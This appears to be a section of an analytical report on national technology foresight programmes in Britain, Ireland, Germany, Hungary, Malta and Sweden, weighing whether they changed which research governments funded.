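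Others at the Berlin workshop had complaints. Böhle reports that some participants had not understood how much influence they would have, were disappointed when topics they had fought for disappeared, and in some cases suspected a hidden agenda. People also asked whether the selection had kept lobbyists out, and whether anyone who was not a lobbyist had enough reason to stay involved. Meister and colleagues had written in 2001 that choosing the lead visions was a political task that the ministry could not hand over to participants, but evidently not all participants had understood this. The position is reasonable, since a minister, unlike the 1,462 mostly nominated participants, answers to voters for the budget.

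### The case for wider participation, and the doubts

Loveridge and Street (2005) point out in *Inclusive foresight* that almost all the programmes of the 1990s had a social dimension, at least by implication, but most let only technological experts take part. Several of the programmes concluded that their successors should include more people. Van Zwanenberg and colleagues give another reason to include more people. When experts decide what an economy or society "needs", their reports often obscure a choice about whose needs count and which technologies might meet them. For example, a list of promising crops can look purely technical even though it assumes that farmers should aim for higher yields rather than use less water.

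Loveridge and Street accept that a more inclusive programme would need careful management to avoid becoming chaotic, and that nobody had yet put their ideas into practice. They argue that people should be included in decisions that affect them, whether or not wider groups give better advice. Many organisers assumed that wider groups do, on the grounds that a broader range of perspectives yields more ideas, but Cuhls writes that "proof for this assumption is still lacking". Nor had anyone been able to show that younger participants were more creative. Workshops also take time to produce anything original, because strangers need to get to know each other first. Cuhls had worked on Futur, which gives these doubts some weight.

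There is better evidence for mixing different kinds of expert. Researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences used the German Delphi survey of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998 to test whether organisers should rely on top specialists and trust respondents to rate their own knowledge. Self-rating was an acceptable way to select experts. But the more highly people rated their knowledge, the more optimistic they were, partly because they underestimated how hard it is to make an innovation work and get people to adopt it. The top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. The researchers recommended a fair mixture of people with different levels and types of knowledge, and thought this gave large surveys an advantage over small panels of specialists. These findings reflect poorly on the first British programme, where industry supplied most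 of the panel members and the survey's dates mostly turned out to be too early.

The Austrian research does not show that laypeople would have done better still. The 1,127 people who answered the survey came from science, business, administration and organisations representing users, so even the less specialised among them probably had some professional connection with the subject. The organisers of Japan's seventh survey considered involving the general public, but Böhle reports that they lacked the time and money and recruited experts from the social and cultural sciences instead. More recently, *Participatory foresight for technology assessment* describes a standard procedure, CIVISTI, in which citizens and other groups jointly produce advice on research agendas. None of the large programmes discussed here tried anything comparable, so they provide almost no evidence of how well non-experts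 would have advised.

### Did governments listen more to wider groups?

Wider participation by itself seems to have made little difference to whether governments acted, though in theory it could help or hurt. Speakers at a discussion that the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000) summarised expected Foresight reports to have more influence because civil servants had not written them. Böhle thinks broad involvement can give a ministry political support for new research priorities. But every new group also brings its own interests. Georghiou and Keenan expected that the British programme might have to choose between setting clear priorities and building better networks, because institutions exist to promote a particular point of view.

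In Britain, Lord Sainsbury said in 2002 that Foresight had so far affected spending priorities "a little". As an example of a ministry taking up a report, he cited the Home Office and the report on crime. The Home Office had paid for the crime panel and planned to use its findings in its own strategy, which probably explains the uptake better than the range of people on the panel does.

Futur is harder to interpret because the ministry brought in new kinds of participant and, at the same time, began steering the process itself, with the minister choosing the topics. In the earlier German surveys the ministry had provided the money, but more neutral organisers had run the process and the ministry had not been the main user of the results. *Strategic dialogues for research policy making in Germany* argues that foresight results are not enough to influence research policy, and that somebody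 has to work out with policymakers what the results mean for their plans. The later rounds of Futur are consistent with this, since the ministry had still not decided what to do with their five proposals, even though they belonged to the same broad dialogue that had produced the first four lead visions.

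## Did the British programme change which research was funded?

Judging whether foresight changed British research funding means comparing the research that public bodies funded after 1995 with the research they would have funded without the programme. The difference is called additionality, and it is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have been funded otherwise. The comparison is easiest for schemes that the government created in response to foresight, and much harder for the research councils' ordinary budgets, which were many times larger.

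### Money set aside for foresight

The most direct result was the Foresight Challenge, a competition the government launched in May 1995. It offered public money for joint projects between companies and universities or research organisations, on subjects the programme had identified as priorities. More than 500 groups applied and 24 won. One winner was a centre that applied film, video and computing to multimedia. In another project, which Stewart thought nobody would have predicted, financial institutions worked on risk with the government's defence research agency.

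The government also used LINK, an older scheme for joint research by companies and publicly funded scientists. By 1997, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, the whole scheme concentrated on foresight priorities. Some of its new programmes followed a panel's advice closely. Foresight Vehicle, for example, which aimed at cleaner and safer cars, acted on one of the Transport panel's main recommendations, and Hansard (1997) records that ministers had announced £5 million for it.

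Published totals for these schemes vary widely, mostly because only some include company money. Ministers gave Parliament running totals in April 1996 (Hansard 1996), June 1998 (Hansard 1998) and July 1998 (Hansard 1998). Georghiou and Keenan give another set in the UNIDO proceedings.

| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| £40 million | Public money announced for the Foresight Challenge, over three years | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology |
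| £30 million | Public money for the Challenge's 24 projects, to which companies added £64 million | UNIDO |
| £67.5 million | Public money for 15 new LINK programmes over their whole lives, as of June 1997 | Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology |
| £170 million | 19 new LINK programmes, as of June 1998 | Hansard |
| £160 million | The same number of LINK programmes, a month later | Hansard |
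| £200 million | All new foresight initiatives over four years, public and private, as of April 1996 | Hansard |
| Over £350 million | All collaborative research reflecting foresight priorities since 1995, public and private, as of July 1998 | Hansard |

The two Challenge figures differ by £10 million, the sum that ministers later offered through a smaller competition, the Foresight LINK Awards, so the difference may have gone there. The LINK totals more than doubled in a year, probably because ministers had started to include the companies' share. If companies matched public money pound for pound, the 15 programmes of 1997 were worth £135 million including the companies' share, and 19 programmes of the same average size would be worth £171 million.

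The £200 million total is harder to reconcile. The minister listed £36 million for equipment, £60 million for the Challenge and £70 million for LINK, which leaves £34 million for everything else, but his two examples of other spending came to £50 million. One was the trade ministry's "information society initiative", which he included because it addressed "several priority areas" that the panels had identified.

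All of these sums were small beside the science budget, which the Office of Science and Technology passed to the research councils and a few other bodies. That budget was £1,330 million for 1997–98, according to Hansard (1997). If the government spread the £30 million for the Challenge and the £67.5 million for LINK over four years, it spent about £24 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the science budget. Stewart himself called the £30 million "small beer" compared with the roughly £100 million that one council received for basic research in particle physics and astronomy.

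Physics World puts the total funding at over £350 million by the start of 1997, but adds that little of it was "new". The science minister, David Hunt, had warned when the first panel reports came out that foresight was "not about massive injections of money", as the journalist Kam Patel reported. The programme could still have changed which research was funded, since a ministry can take £1 million from one project and give it to another without spending more overall. Whether it did depends on whether the projects that won would have gone ahead anyway.

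Some of the winning projects might have gone ahead without the Challenge. Stewart wrote that there was no evidence that industry would have put up its share without foresight, but not much evidence that it wouldn't have. A company that already plans to spend £2 million on a project has good reason to enter a competition that might cover part of the cost. Stewart also reported that many of the unsuccessful bids went on to other funders, such as the research councils and LINK, and that many university departments eventually got their money. He presented this as an extra benefit of the Challenge, since it had prompted people to write the proposals. It also suggests that other funders might have supported some of the winners.

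There are better reasons to think the Challenge had some effect. According to the minister's statement of July 1998, some projects involved businesses that had never worked with academic or government scientists. Companies only had to match the public money, but they contributed more than twice that amount, so they evidently thought the projects worthwhile.

After that, progress depended heavily on individuals. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology found that a priority usually moved forward only if a "project champion", often a part-time volunteer, persuaded all the participants to work together and then a ministry to pay. Many priorities had no champion and progressed slowly. Some critics also compared the money for following up foresight with the trade ministry's much larger cuts to its technology budget in the same years.

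### Scotland's grant and the universities' block grants

Scotland offers perhaps the clearest case of research being funded that otherwise would not have been. British universities received public research money from research councils, which paid for particular projects, and from funding councils, which paid block grants that universities could spend as they chose. The Scottish funding council introduced a Research Development Grant in 1997–98 in response to foresight. Its first round gave 17 projects just over £7.5 million over three years, and by June 2001 the scheme had paid out £61 million, according to Times Higher Education's *£8 million for Scots projects* (2001).

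John Sizer, the council's chief executive, described the scheme in a lecture printed in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Technology, Innovation and Society* (2000). Universities competed for grants to fill gaps in research, start new lines of work or combine disciplines, and an expert panel judged the bids. Sizer said the scheme took nearly 8 per cent of the council's research funding and supported unconventional ideas for which no other route existed. His examples included new materials for treating burns and the use of chaos theory to study financial markets and heart disease.

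Sizer was defending his own scheme, and he also justified it by the council's existing worry that its main grant rewarded publication in established disciplines and discouraged collaboration. The council might therefore have created something similar without foresight. Still, the scheme had a new, recurring budget and rules that favoured work the main grant neglected. Few other results of the programme had both.

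The rest of the block grant system hardly responded to foresight. Universities' research grants depended on the Research Assessment Exercise, in which panels of academics graded departments. The foresight Steering Group had asked the funding councils to adjust their formulas to reward work on its priorities. But *Foresight Saga* (Smith and Green, 1996) found that only two of the about 70 assessment panels, those for mechanical engineering and metallurgy, mentioned foresight in their criteria. Green's university, a newer one that specialised in applied research, stood to gain from a change, but anyone could check the count. A chemist choosing what to work on in 1996 therefore had a much stronger financial reason to publish in academic journals than to read the report of the foresight programme's Chemicals panel.

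### What 54 per cent meant

Most of the money that foresight might have redirected was in the research councils' existing budgets. By an official estimate in 1997, 54 per cent of their spending was aligned with foresight priorities, meaning that it could be classed under one of them, whether or not foresight had caused it. Of this spending, £300 million was supposedly for new initiatives.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a council spends £100 million a year. In 1994, before the panels report, it spends £50 million on subjects that later appear in their reports. In 1997 it spends £54 million on them. The council can truthfully report 54 per cent alignment, but it has moved only £4 million to those subjects. If genetics was expanding everywhere and would have received £3 million of that anyway, only £1 million is additional. A council that had moved £20 million, or nothing, could also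 report 54 per cent. To tell these cases apart, officials would have needed the 1994 figure and a good estimate of what the councils had been planning.

The high starting point was almost inevitable, because the priorities covered so much of British science. In December 1997 an MP, Phyllis Starkey, asked how the agriculture ministry had changed its research priorities in response to foresight. The minister replied that some 90 per cent of its research "currently aligns" with the recommendations (Hansard, 1997). He also named three new LINK programmes, on horticulture, aquaculture and livestock. But the 90 per cent figure would probably have been nearly as high if the ministry had changed nothing, because its officials had sat on the relevant panels.

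Relabelling, which means describing research that would have gone ahead anyway as a response to foresight, made the figures still less reliable. A chemist who had studied platinum surfaces for years could apply to renew her grant in 1996 and mention that catalysis was now a national priority. The council could then record the grant under foresight, with no dishonesty on either side, although the experiments and the money were the same as before.

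Councils had a reason to encourage relabelling, because they competed for money from the government that had commissioned the programme. Georghiou and Keenan write that people widely believed a great deal of it had taken place, and that this troubled the programme's managers, who were under pressure to show results. The speed of the councils' response also invites suspicion. In June 1995, barely five weeks after the Steering Group's final report, Hunt told Parliament that the councils' plans showed how well they were "getting on with implementing foresight already" (Hansard, 1995). Five weeks is enough time to write a plan, but hardly enough to design, advertise and award a research programme. The official measures of success were also loose. One of them, which a minister set out in Hansard in June 1996, was the number and value of research programmes "initiated or enhanced" in direct response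 to foresight, so a modest addition to an old programme would count.

Some of the councils' actions were specific enough to look like a real response to the panels' advice. Times Higher Education reported that they were launching or proposing a £10 million programme in bioinformatics, the use of computing to analyse biological data, and another on how genes and environment together affect health. By April 1996 the council for biotechnology had also awarded £15 million in grants under 14 new programmes. But bioinformatics was growing quickly in many countries in the mid-1990s, and a competent council might well have funded it without that advice.

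The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reviewed the programme in 1997 and reached much the same view. The Office of Science and Technology claimed to have greatly influenced the councils' priorities, and cited the large share of their budgets that related to foresight. The parliamentary review concluded that most of this would probably have happened anyway, and that the programme's effects were "more at the margins". This conclusion carries weight because the review was written for Parliament, not for the ministry that ran foresight, and was favourable to the programme in other respects. Some scientists found the conclusion reassuring, because they had feared that foresight would push the councils towards short-term work.

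Georghiou and Keenan interpret the councils' behaviour more generously. They accept that competition for money explains part of it, but think this explanation is too simple. The 1993 White Paper that announced foresight also reorganised the councils, splitting the largest into three. Most councils set up committees of research users to help choose priorities each year, and chief executives came in from industry. The committees needed information about what users might want, and the panel reports supplied it. Georghiou and Keenan conclude that the councils saw foresight as "a resource rather than an imposition".

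This is plausible, and it explains why the councils took up foresight with some enthusiasm although nobody could order them to. But it makes the programme's own effect on funding even harder to establish. Councils with industrial chief executives and user committees would probably have moved towards industry's interests without the programme, and the panel reports may mainly have helped them choose among projects they already favoured.

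The programme's effect seems to have been weaker still in the laboratory. Hanney, Henkel and von Walden Laing (2001), in *Making and implementing foresight policy to engage the academic community*, studied how health and life scientists responded to the programme. Some academics were committed to it, but the response was more limited further down the research system. They point to the government's mixed objectives, the size of the field and the small amount of money behind the policy. A weak response was likely in this case, because the Health and Life Sciences panel had listed only gaps in a field with many other sources of support.

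### The limits of the sponsoring office's authority

The Office of Science and Technology was responsible for less than a quarter of the government's research spending, and had only loose control even of that. The research councils made most of their own decisions, and the office could not simply tell them to follow the panels. Its most direct influence was through money earmarked for particular initiatives. In 1995 Times Higher Education reported that such initiatives would rise from 5 per cent of the science budget to about 9 per cent in the following year. Council officials already disliked this trend, and many feared that foresight would reduce their freedom further. Times Higher Education also reported that a parliamentary committee on science thought it reasonable to ask councils to show that some of their spending went to foresight priorities, but advised the government against using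 the programme in "too directive a way".

The rest of the money belonged to ministries that wanted research for their own purposes, such as testing a new weapon or controlling a cattle disease. In late 1995 the office set up the Whitehall Foresight Group, a committee of fairly senior civil servants, to coordinate their responses. It had little effect and stopped meeting after about a year. Georghiou and Keenan think it was always unrealistic to hope for a large shift in ministries' spending, because ministries tend to fund only research that serves their policies or services. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology raised another possible cause. In 1995 the government had moved the Office of Science and Technology from the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, to the trade ministry, which may have made it harder to coordinate other ministries.

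Other ministers' answers to Starkey's questions in November 1997 show how uneven the results were. The defence ministry gave the most concrete answer (Hansard, 1997). It had set up about six centres to help companies find civil uses for defence research, had realigned several demonstration projects, and now routinely assessed proposals in its corporate research programme for civil potential. The ministry had other reasons to look for civil uses, since military budgets had shrunk after the Cold War, but it had at least changed how it chose and used research.

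The health department replied that its programmes were already broad enough to include many of the recommendations (Hansard, 1997). It described one of three themes in a planned reorganisation, new and emerging technologies, as "Foresight related", but had not yet decided what the theme would contain. The international development secretary reported no changes and said that the first programme had barely dealt with her department's subject (Hansard, 1997).

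The Labour government that took office in May 1997 tried to give foresight more authority. Within four weeks it commissioned a review of what each ministry was doing, published that October as the Office of Science and Technology's *Report on the Whitehall audit of the Foresight programme* (1997). It then revived the civil servants' group and created a second group, of ministers, to check on its progress. In June 1998 ministers reported that departments' involvement was at its highest level ever. But involvement included activities such as helping to plan the next round, much of which a ministry could do without reallocating any money.

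In 1995 the Royal Society had called this imbalance its greatest concern. It feared that the research councils would feel obliged to carry out as many recommendations as possible while other ministries and industry did much less. This, it warned, would cause a "major distortion" of the councils' programmes. It was largely right that the councils would respond more than the others. But if the parliamentary review was right that funding changed only at the margins, the response was too small to distort the programmes much.

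### What companies did with the results

The government expected companies to turn the panels' ideas into products. Between 1995 and 1998 the organisers held about 600 events and distributed 130,000 reports, but the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology heard that the message was not reaching the boardrooms of large companies, or small companies in general. The Royal Society's *Foresight* (1998) similarly reported that the programme had reached companies' technical experts, but that few major boardrooms had discussed it at any length. From 1997 the organisers gave priority to reaching managers outside research departments, and they dropped "technology" from the programme's name partly for that reason.

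Large companies did not expect the panels to teach them anything new about their main technologies. Georghiou and Keenan found that some used the reports to support internal requests for funding, while others read reports from panels outside their industry to find technologies they could borrow. A research manager who wanted more money for sensors, for example, could show the board that a national panel thought sensors important and that competitors might invest first. The manager already knew what she wanted, so foresight affected the decision, if at all, by strengthening her case.

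The clearest industrial example comes from a discussion in July 2000, summarised by the Foundation for Science and Technology. Colin Humphreys, a materials scientist at Cambridge, said that a large network of collaborators had transferred turbine-blade technology from aircraft engines to power stations, and that the network would not have existed without foresight. Another participant credited foresight with securing money for solar-cell research for the first time in Britain. Others were less impressed, and one had found that engineering companies were interested in the panels' questions but not in their answers. These are recollections from a single meeting, but the turbine example at least shows how foresight could have had an effect, by connecting aircraft and power engineers who might not otherwise have met. It also fits the judgement in almost every assessment of the programme that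 foresight was better at building networks than at redirecting budgets.

### The spending review of 1998

Foresight may also have helped science as a whole get more money. The new government reviewed all public spending during its first 18 months and gave science a substantial increase. Georghiou and Keenan call this "possibly" one of the programme's most important outcomes. They argue that scientists and officials could tell the Treasury (the finance ministry) that they had already set priorities, and could use the panels' reports to describe the wealth that research might create.

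Georghiou and Keenan admit that the effect is difficult to attribute. Most of the increase went on renewing infrastructure, which laboratories needed whether or not they worked on foresight priorities. The government was also new, and may have wanted to spend more on science anyway. The connection is closer in Scotland, where the funding council added £4 million to its Research Development Grant after the review, in recognition of the scheme's success, according to Times Higher Education. If Georghiou and Keenan are right about the larger increase, foresight affected how much research the government funded more than which research it funded. This would benefit scientists considerably, but the White Paper had promised a different benefit.

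### Costs, and the fields left off the lists

The Royal Society warned in 1995 that funders might automatically give low priority to any field the panels had not mentioned. By 1998 it thought marine biology and tropical medicine had suffered in this way "without good cause". The parliamentary review, which had made the same complaint about nanotechnology, called for the government to reassess the list continually. Some scientists also worried that foresight was displacing good speculative research, although the review gave no figures for this.

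These complaints are among the better evidence that the lists affected funding, because a list that funders ignored could not have harmed the fields missing from it. An omission could rule out applicants to competitions such as the Foresight Challenge, who had to show that their project matched a priority. It probably did less harm in the councils' ordinary budgets, where more than half of all spending matched some priority and the rest continued anyway.

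By 1997 the programme had cost the Office of Science and Technology over £6 million in staff time and consultancy, and the unpaid time of panel members and other participants was probably worth more. The Royal Society argued in 1998 that the effort should be in proportion to the money available afterwards. It considered a highly elaborate exercise inappropriate if there was little new money and only a slight change in how the government spent the rest. In 2001 it was still asking the government for a detailed, quantitative analysis of what foresight had achieved.

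## What did the programmes change in Ireland, Germany, Hungary and elsewhere?

Ireland is the clearest case of a government spending money because a foresight exercise had recommended it. The Irish panels reported in April 1999, and by March 2000 the government had created a research fund of IR£560 million, called the Technology Foresight Fund, and announced a foundation to manage it. Governments in Germany, Hungary and Sweden did much less with their results, although companies, research institutes and eventually some officials used them.

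### Ireland's exercise and the National Development Plan

The Irish government promised a foresight exercise in a 1996 White Paper, as part of a new system for deciding which science and technology to support. The system consisted of a committee of officials, a cabinet sub-committee and an advisory body, the Irish Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (ICSTI). In March 1998 the science minister, Noel Treacy, asked the council to start the foresight exercise.

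According to *Technology Foresight Ireland*, ICSTI's overview of the results, the council wanted the panels to report early enough to influence the National Development Plan for 2000 to 2006. The government had to send that plan to the European Commission later in 1999, in connection with the next round of European structural funds. The council therefore gave the panels twelve months, and accepted that they would produce less detail than an exercise lasting three to five years.

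Ireland's eight panels had 180 members, almost 60 per cent of them from industry. They wrote scenarios for the years to 2015. Halfway through, they published drafts, which another 430 people discussed at workshops. The British programme had consulted about 10,000 people, but Ireland was a much smaller country, with fewer than four million inhabitants.

The chemicals and pharmaceuticals panel wanted the US Food and Drug Administration to open an office in Ireland and help develop faster procedures for testing new products. The energy panel wanted research on wave power, and the transport panel wanted a minister for transport. The council endorsed all eight panel reports, but it requested a large sum only to build world-class research in selected parts of biotechnology and of information and communications technology, proposing a fund of IR£500 million over five years.

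The council had an easier choice than the British Steering Group, which had refused to choose between sectors. All the panels expected information technology to contribute to their sectors, and three gave biotechnology a central role, so the council could favour both fields without obviously disadvantaging any industry.

Some panel members also stood to gain. David McConnell, who chaired the health and life sciences panel, was a professor of genetics at Trinity College Dublin, and two other members came from his department. Their panel called for immediate investment in biotechnology. The information technology panel included managers from Intel, Ericsson and an IBM subsidiary. The members knew their subjects well, but they could also be expected to think those subjects important.

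### From the request to the fund

The National Development Plan set aside IR£1.95 billion for research, technology and innovation, including IR£560 million for the foresight fund. Brian Sweeney, the head of Siemens in Ireland, had chaired the task force in charge of the foresight panels. In The Irish Times' *Foundation needed to make State a centre for research excellence*, he then argued for spending the money through a dedicated foundation that would back outstanding individuals, use international peer review and have its own laboratories.

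Ministers were still consulting on how to distribute the money in February 2000, according to the Irish parliament's official record (Oireachtas, 2000). The scheme they announced on 8 March was close to what Sweeney had wanted. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment (2000) promised a research foundation that would choose projects by international peer review and could set up its own laboratories if necessary. The foundation became Science Foundation Ireland, which opened its first competition that July.

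The council asked for IR£500 million over five years, or IR£100 million a year. The government planned a larger total, IR£560 million, but spread it over seven years, or IR£80 million a year. Even so, Ireland, with about a sixteenth of Britain's population, planned to spend more than twice as much each year as the British government had put into the Foresight Challenge and LINK.

Later sources give the fund's size in euros, and they disagree. Lynch (2003), in *Forfás*, puts it at €711 million, which is IR£560 million at the official conversion rate. Science Foundation Ireland, in its own history, puts it at €646 million, but the news site Silicon Republic reported that figure as the foundation's budget for 2000 to 2006.

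The most likely explanation is that the foundation did not receive the whole fund. ERCIM News' *Irish Government invests over EUR 635 Million in Basic Research* (2000) reported that €63 million would go to Media Lab Europe, a new Dublin institute for multimedia and internet research, in partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Subtracting that from €711 million leaves €648 million, within €2 million of the foundation's figure.

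Other figures are harder to reconcile. The same newsletter gave the whole fund as just over €635 million, the euro equivalent of the council's original IR£500 million, so the writer may have converted a rounded sum. In April 2001 a member of parliament put the money for the institute at IR£28 million, or about €36 million (Oireachtas, 2001).

The same member complained that the government had chosen the institute without a tender, despite promising to award the fund's grants by competition. By February 2005 Media Lab Europe had collapsed, and opposition members were asking whether this was a serious setback for Irish research (Oireachtas, *Company Closures*, 2005). If the €63 million figure is right, about 9 per cent of the foresight fund went to an institute that closed before the plan ended.

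### Would Ireland have spent the money anyway?

Ministers said the fund was a response to the foresight reports, and Lynch, the council's secretary, wrote that the exercise had "led to" both the fund and the foundation. But the ministers had commissioned the exercise, and Lynch worked for the body that ran it. There are also several other reasons an Irish government might have spent more on research in 2000.

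The most obvious explanation for the foresight fund is that Ireland could afford it. Irish exports had risen from IR£15 billion in 1991 to IR£46 billion in 1998, and the deputy prime minister, Mary Harney, said the fund drew on "the benefits of our recent economic success". The fund was also less than a third of the plan's money for research and innovation. Later spending also followed the economy. *The Science Budget 2008 2009* reports that state spending on science and technology grew strongly from 2000 to 2007 but rose only 0.8 per cent in 2009, when Ireland was in a deep recession.

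The boom explains how the government could afford a request of this size, but not why ministers created a separate fund for two fields instead of raising every university's grant or spending the money on roads.

Ireland's dependence on foreign companies explains more of that choice. Fifty companies made half the country's exports, and only 13 of them did any research and development. The council worried that a company with a factory in Ireland but no laboratory could easily move elsewhere. Low taxes had attracted many of these companies but gave them little reason to do research there. Companies can deduct research spending from their taxable profits, so spending £1 million would have saved a company about £380,000 in tax in Germany, where the council put the rate at 38 per cent, but only £100,000 to £125,000 in Ireland.

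The state agencies that recruited foreign companies had their own reasons to want a research fund. Forfás (2000), the government's advisory agency on enterprise, welcomed the fund as part of a new industrial strategy and expected it to help those agencies attract high-technology projects. Information and communications technology already made up 40 per cent of Irish exports, and nine of the world's ten largest pharmaceutical companies had major plants in the country. An official writing an industrial strategy in 1999 would probably have thought of computing and biotechnology without the help of eight panels.

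Before the panels reported, the education ministry had also announced a programme to pay for research facilities in universities and colleges, which the council welcomed in its overview. Orla Feely, the president of University College Dublin, later said that this programme had "transformed the Irish research landscape" (Kearns, *€750 million investment package to transform Ireland's research infrastructure*). Irish universities would therefore have had better laboratories without foresight. The council argued that they also needed money for researchers in a few chosen fields, which the programme did not provide.

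Together, these explanations suggest that Ireland would have spent more on research after 2000 anyway, and that much of the increase would have gone to computing and biotechnology. They explain the fund itself less well. The council had asked the enterprise ministry for a fund of a specific size for two specific fields, and within a year the ministry had created a very similar one. Ministers could have chosen the same fields without the exercise, but they would have been less likely to create a separate fund of this size at the same time.

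The fund also appears to have provided new money rather than renaming existing spending. The department described it as additional to what the state already spent. In its first competition, the foundation offered up to €1.3 million a year, or about IR£1 million, for a single researcher and a team of up to 12 people. The member of parliament who criticised the Media Lab said that computer science and mathematics had received about £500,000 a year over the previous decade, for 12 projects. If that is roughly right, one of the new awards could be worth twice as much each year as those 12 projects together.

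Havas and colleagues treat Ireland as an exception to the rule that foresight takes a long time to affect policy. Its quick effect there owed a lot to the National Development Plan. The government had to decide on seven years of spending within months of receiving the reports, and the council had a costed proposal ready.

### What became of the foundation

Science Foundation Ireland became an independent statutory body in 2003. By the mid-2000s it was funding 107 lead researchers in biotechnology, with commitments of more than €229 million, and 94 in information and communications technology (O'Cleirich 2005, *Science Foundation Ireland*). In 2007 it awarded €156.6 million in grants, or about IR£123 million. Before allowing for inflation, this was more than the annual spending the council had originally wanted.

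The foundation's director defended these results before a parliamentary committee in June 2009 (Oireachtas, 2009). He called the decision to set up the foundation "a leap in the dark". He said that companies' research spending had since doubled from about €800 million to €1.6 billion a year. The foundation's scientists, he added, had been directly connected with 36 per cent of the previous year's new agreements between foreign investors and IDA Ireland, the agency that recruited them. He also cited two favourable reviews, both of which said it was too early for a full judgement.

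It is hard to tell how much of this the foundation caused. Companies would probably have spent more on research in a booming economy anyway, and a scientist could be connected with an investment that the company had already decided to make. The director's figures matter more for judging whether the foundation was a good investment than for judging whether foresight changed what the government funded, since foresight can lead a government to fund something it otherwise would not have, even if the results are disappointing.

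By 2009 the foundation's remit had widened to include sustainable energy, for which the energy panel had wanted a research programme ten years earlier. In 2013 the government allowed the foundation to fund applied research as well. In August 2024 the government merged it with the Irish Research Council to form Research Ireland, which still supports both fields chosen in 1999. Research Ireland's *Minister Lawless announces €63.84m to accelerate commercialisation of research across Ireland* announced two centres for turning research into products, one for medical treatments and one for information and communications technology.

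### Germany's Delphi surveys and the election of 1998

The German research ministry had a more modest aim for its 1993 Delphi survey, which was to find out whether the method worked in Germany and whether experts would accept it. Cuhls writes that the results did not lead directly to priorities, although the ministry and many companies consulted them. She thinks the results contributed to changes in the education and research system and to talks between industry and the large research organisations. She does not link the results to any particular programme or budget, so the claim is hard to test.

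Companies used the survey in more specific ways. One large chemical company made its own assessment of the survey's topics, discussed them in working groups, and used this work to build a strategy that ran until 2010. The pharmaceutical company Janssen-Cilag ran its own Delphi survey on how doctors in private practice would keep up with new medical technology. National associations of machinery and electrical manufacturers used the data to advise their members on future markets.

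A survey can help a company in this way even if the government does not act on it. In 1994, a manager at a chemical company could look up when each of more than a thousand developments might arrive and which obstacles experts expected, then concentrate on the few that affected her products. But most companies kept such work confidential, and Cuhls (in UNIDO) describes the evidence that taking part improved their planning as "sporadic", so it is hard to say how many companies made different investments as a result.

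The Fraunhofer Society, a large German organisation for applied research, used the results of the next big Delphi survey to evaluate its institutes, checking whether they worked in fields that the experts considered important for the future. This is one of the few German examples of an organisation using a Delphi survey to judge existing research. However, one of the society's institutes had run the survey, so the society was more likely than most to take the results seriously.

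The ministry wanted this next survey, published in early 1998, to have more influence on policy, and planned to use the data strategically and derive research priorities from them. A steering committee of ten prominent people from business and academia oversaw the work. More than 100 specialists prepared questions on 1,070 topics in 12 fields, including what the government should do to bring each development about. The questions suited German conditions better than the translated questionnaire of 1993. About 7,000 experts received the questionnaire, and 1,856 gave valid answers in the second round.

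The organisers had planned activities to put the results into practice, but a general election that September brought in a new government. It needed time to organise itself and associated the survey with its predecessor, so the survey lost its client. The new government preferred to start its own programme, which became Futur.

Companies did not depend on the ministry in the same way, and more of them used the 1998 survey than the 1993 one. Cuhls argues that people used the data enough, because the survey was mainly meant to provide information. That seems generous, since she also writes that the ministry had intended to use it to work out priorities, and by that standard the survey failed.

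The election is probably not the whole explanation. The outgoing government had stayed in office for five years after the 1993 survey without deriving priorities directly from it. The second survey might have had more influence, because its organisers had planned for its use, but ministers had not yet decided to use it when the government changed.

### Hungary's slow influence

The Hungarian programme had a client throughout, but few of its recommendations led to action. Havas and colleagues date it to 1997–2001 and call it the first full-scale national foresight exercise in a country moving from central planning to a market economy. A steering group and seven panels assessed the country's situation, described several possible futures and proposed policies.

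An international panel that included Luke Georghiou evaluated the programme in 2004, partly through a survey with 62 responses. Respondents thought its most important effects were cultural. The programme had encouraged people to take a longer view and work across disciplines, at a time when immediate economic problems dominated politics and the memory of central planning made long-term thinking suspect. They rated its effects on its original objectives as quite weak, especially its influence on research in industry and the public sector.

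Sixty-two responses are not many, and people who enjoyed the programme were probably more likely to reply. That bias would make the cultural effects look larger than they were. It also makes the low rating for influence on research more convincing, because even a fairly sympathetic group saw little influence.

The evaluators found traces of the programme's ideas in later government policies on transport, health, the environment and information technology, and in strategy papers from the prime minister's office. Officials had sometimes copied passages word for word. They had come across the ideas through personal contacts, or had found a finished text on the subject when they needed one.

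After the evaluation, Havas and colleagues found more examples. The National Development Plan for 2004 to 2006 relied heavily on the steering group's visions of Hungary's future. The country's first strategy for science, technology and innovation also referred to them explicitly. The government approved that strategy in March 2007, almost ten years after the programme began. Havas had worked on the programme himself, but readers can check these claims against the published texts.

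Copied passages show that officials read the reports, but they are weak evidence of what the government did. An official could copy two pages on the future of railways from a foresight report and leave the railway budget unchanged. Havas and colleagues report that the government acted on few of the programme's many recommendations. One reason they give is that ambitious proposals tend to cut across the responsibilities of several ministries, so no single minister has the authority to carry them out.

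In its exercise of 2002 to 2004, Malta tried to avoid this kind of uncertainty by deciding in advance what would count as success. For a pilot project on information technology and education, the organisers sought specific changes or references in the national development plan, which they could later check for. A later analysis concluded that the project had met its objectives, and named an updated research and innovation strategy for 2003 to 2006 as the main result. But Malta was revising many of its policies as it prepared to join the European Union, and might have updated this one anyway.

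### Sweden's two rounds

Sweden's first foresight round, from 1998 to 2000, was meant to encourage long-term thinking, so it could have succeeded without leading to a large new research fund. The second round, from 2002 to 2004, had a better chance to influence national policy because the government was preparing a national innovation strategy and a Research Bill setting out its research policy for parliament.

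The organisers missed that opportunity. An international team evaluated the second round in 2005, and Havas and colleagues summarise the team's findings. Civil servants told the evaluators that the synthesis report had arrived too late to influence the Research Bill and that the organisers had done too little to promote the results within government. Some of the report's proposals were so broad that they went beyond the powers of any one ministry.

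Readers also saw the Swedish synthesis report as party-political, which damaged its credibility. A civil servant drafting a bill can cite a report by independent experts without much risk, but citing one that seems to favour a party invites objections from the others. The report also competed with the plentiful advice on research and innovation that ministries already received, and officials did not have time to read so many similar documents.

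The evaluators found little sign of direct influence on political decisions. The main users were research organisations, consultancies and foundations, and the most visible result was a series of forums where young people debated the future. Nearly everyone who took part enjoyed it and learned from it, and many made useful contacts, which some expected to help their careers.

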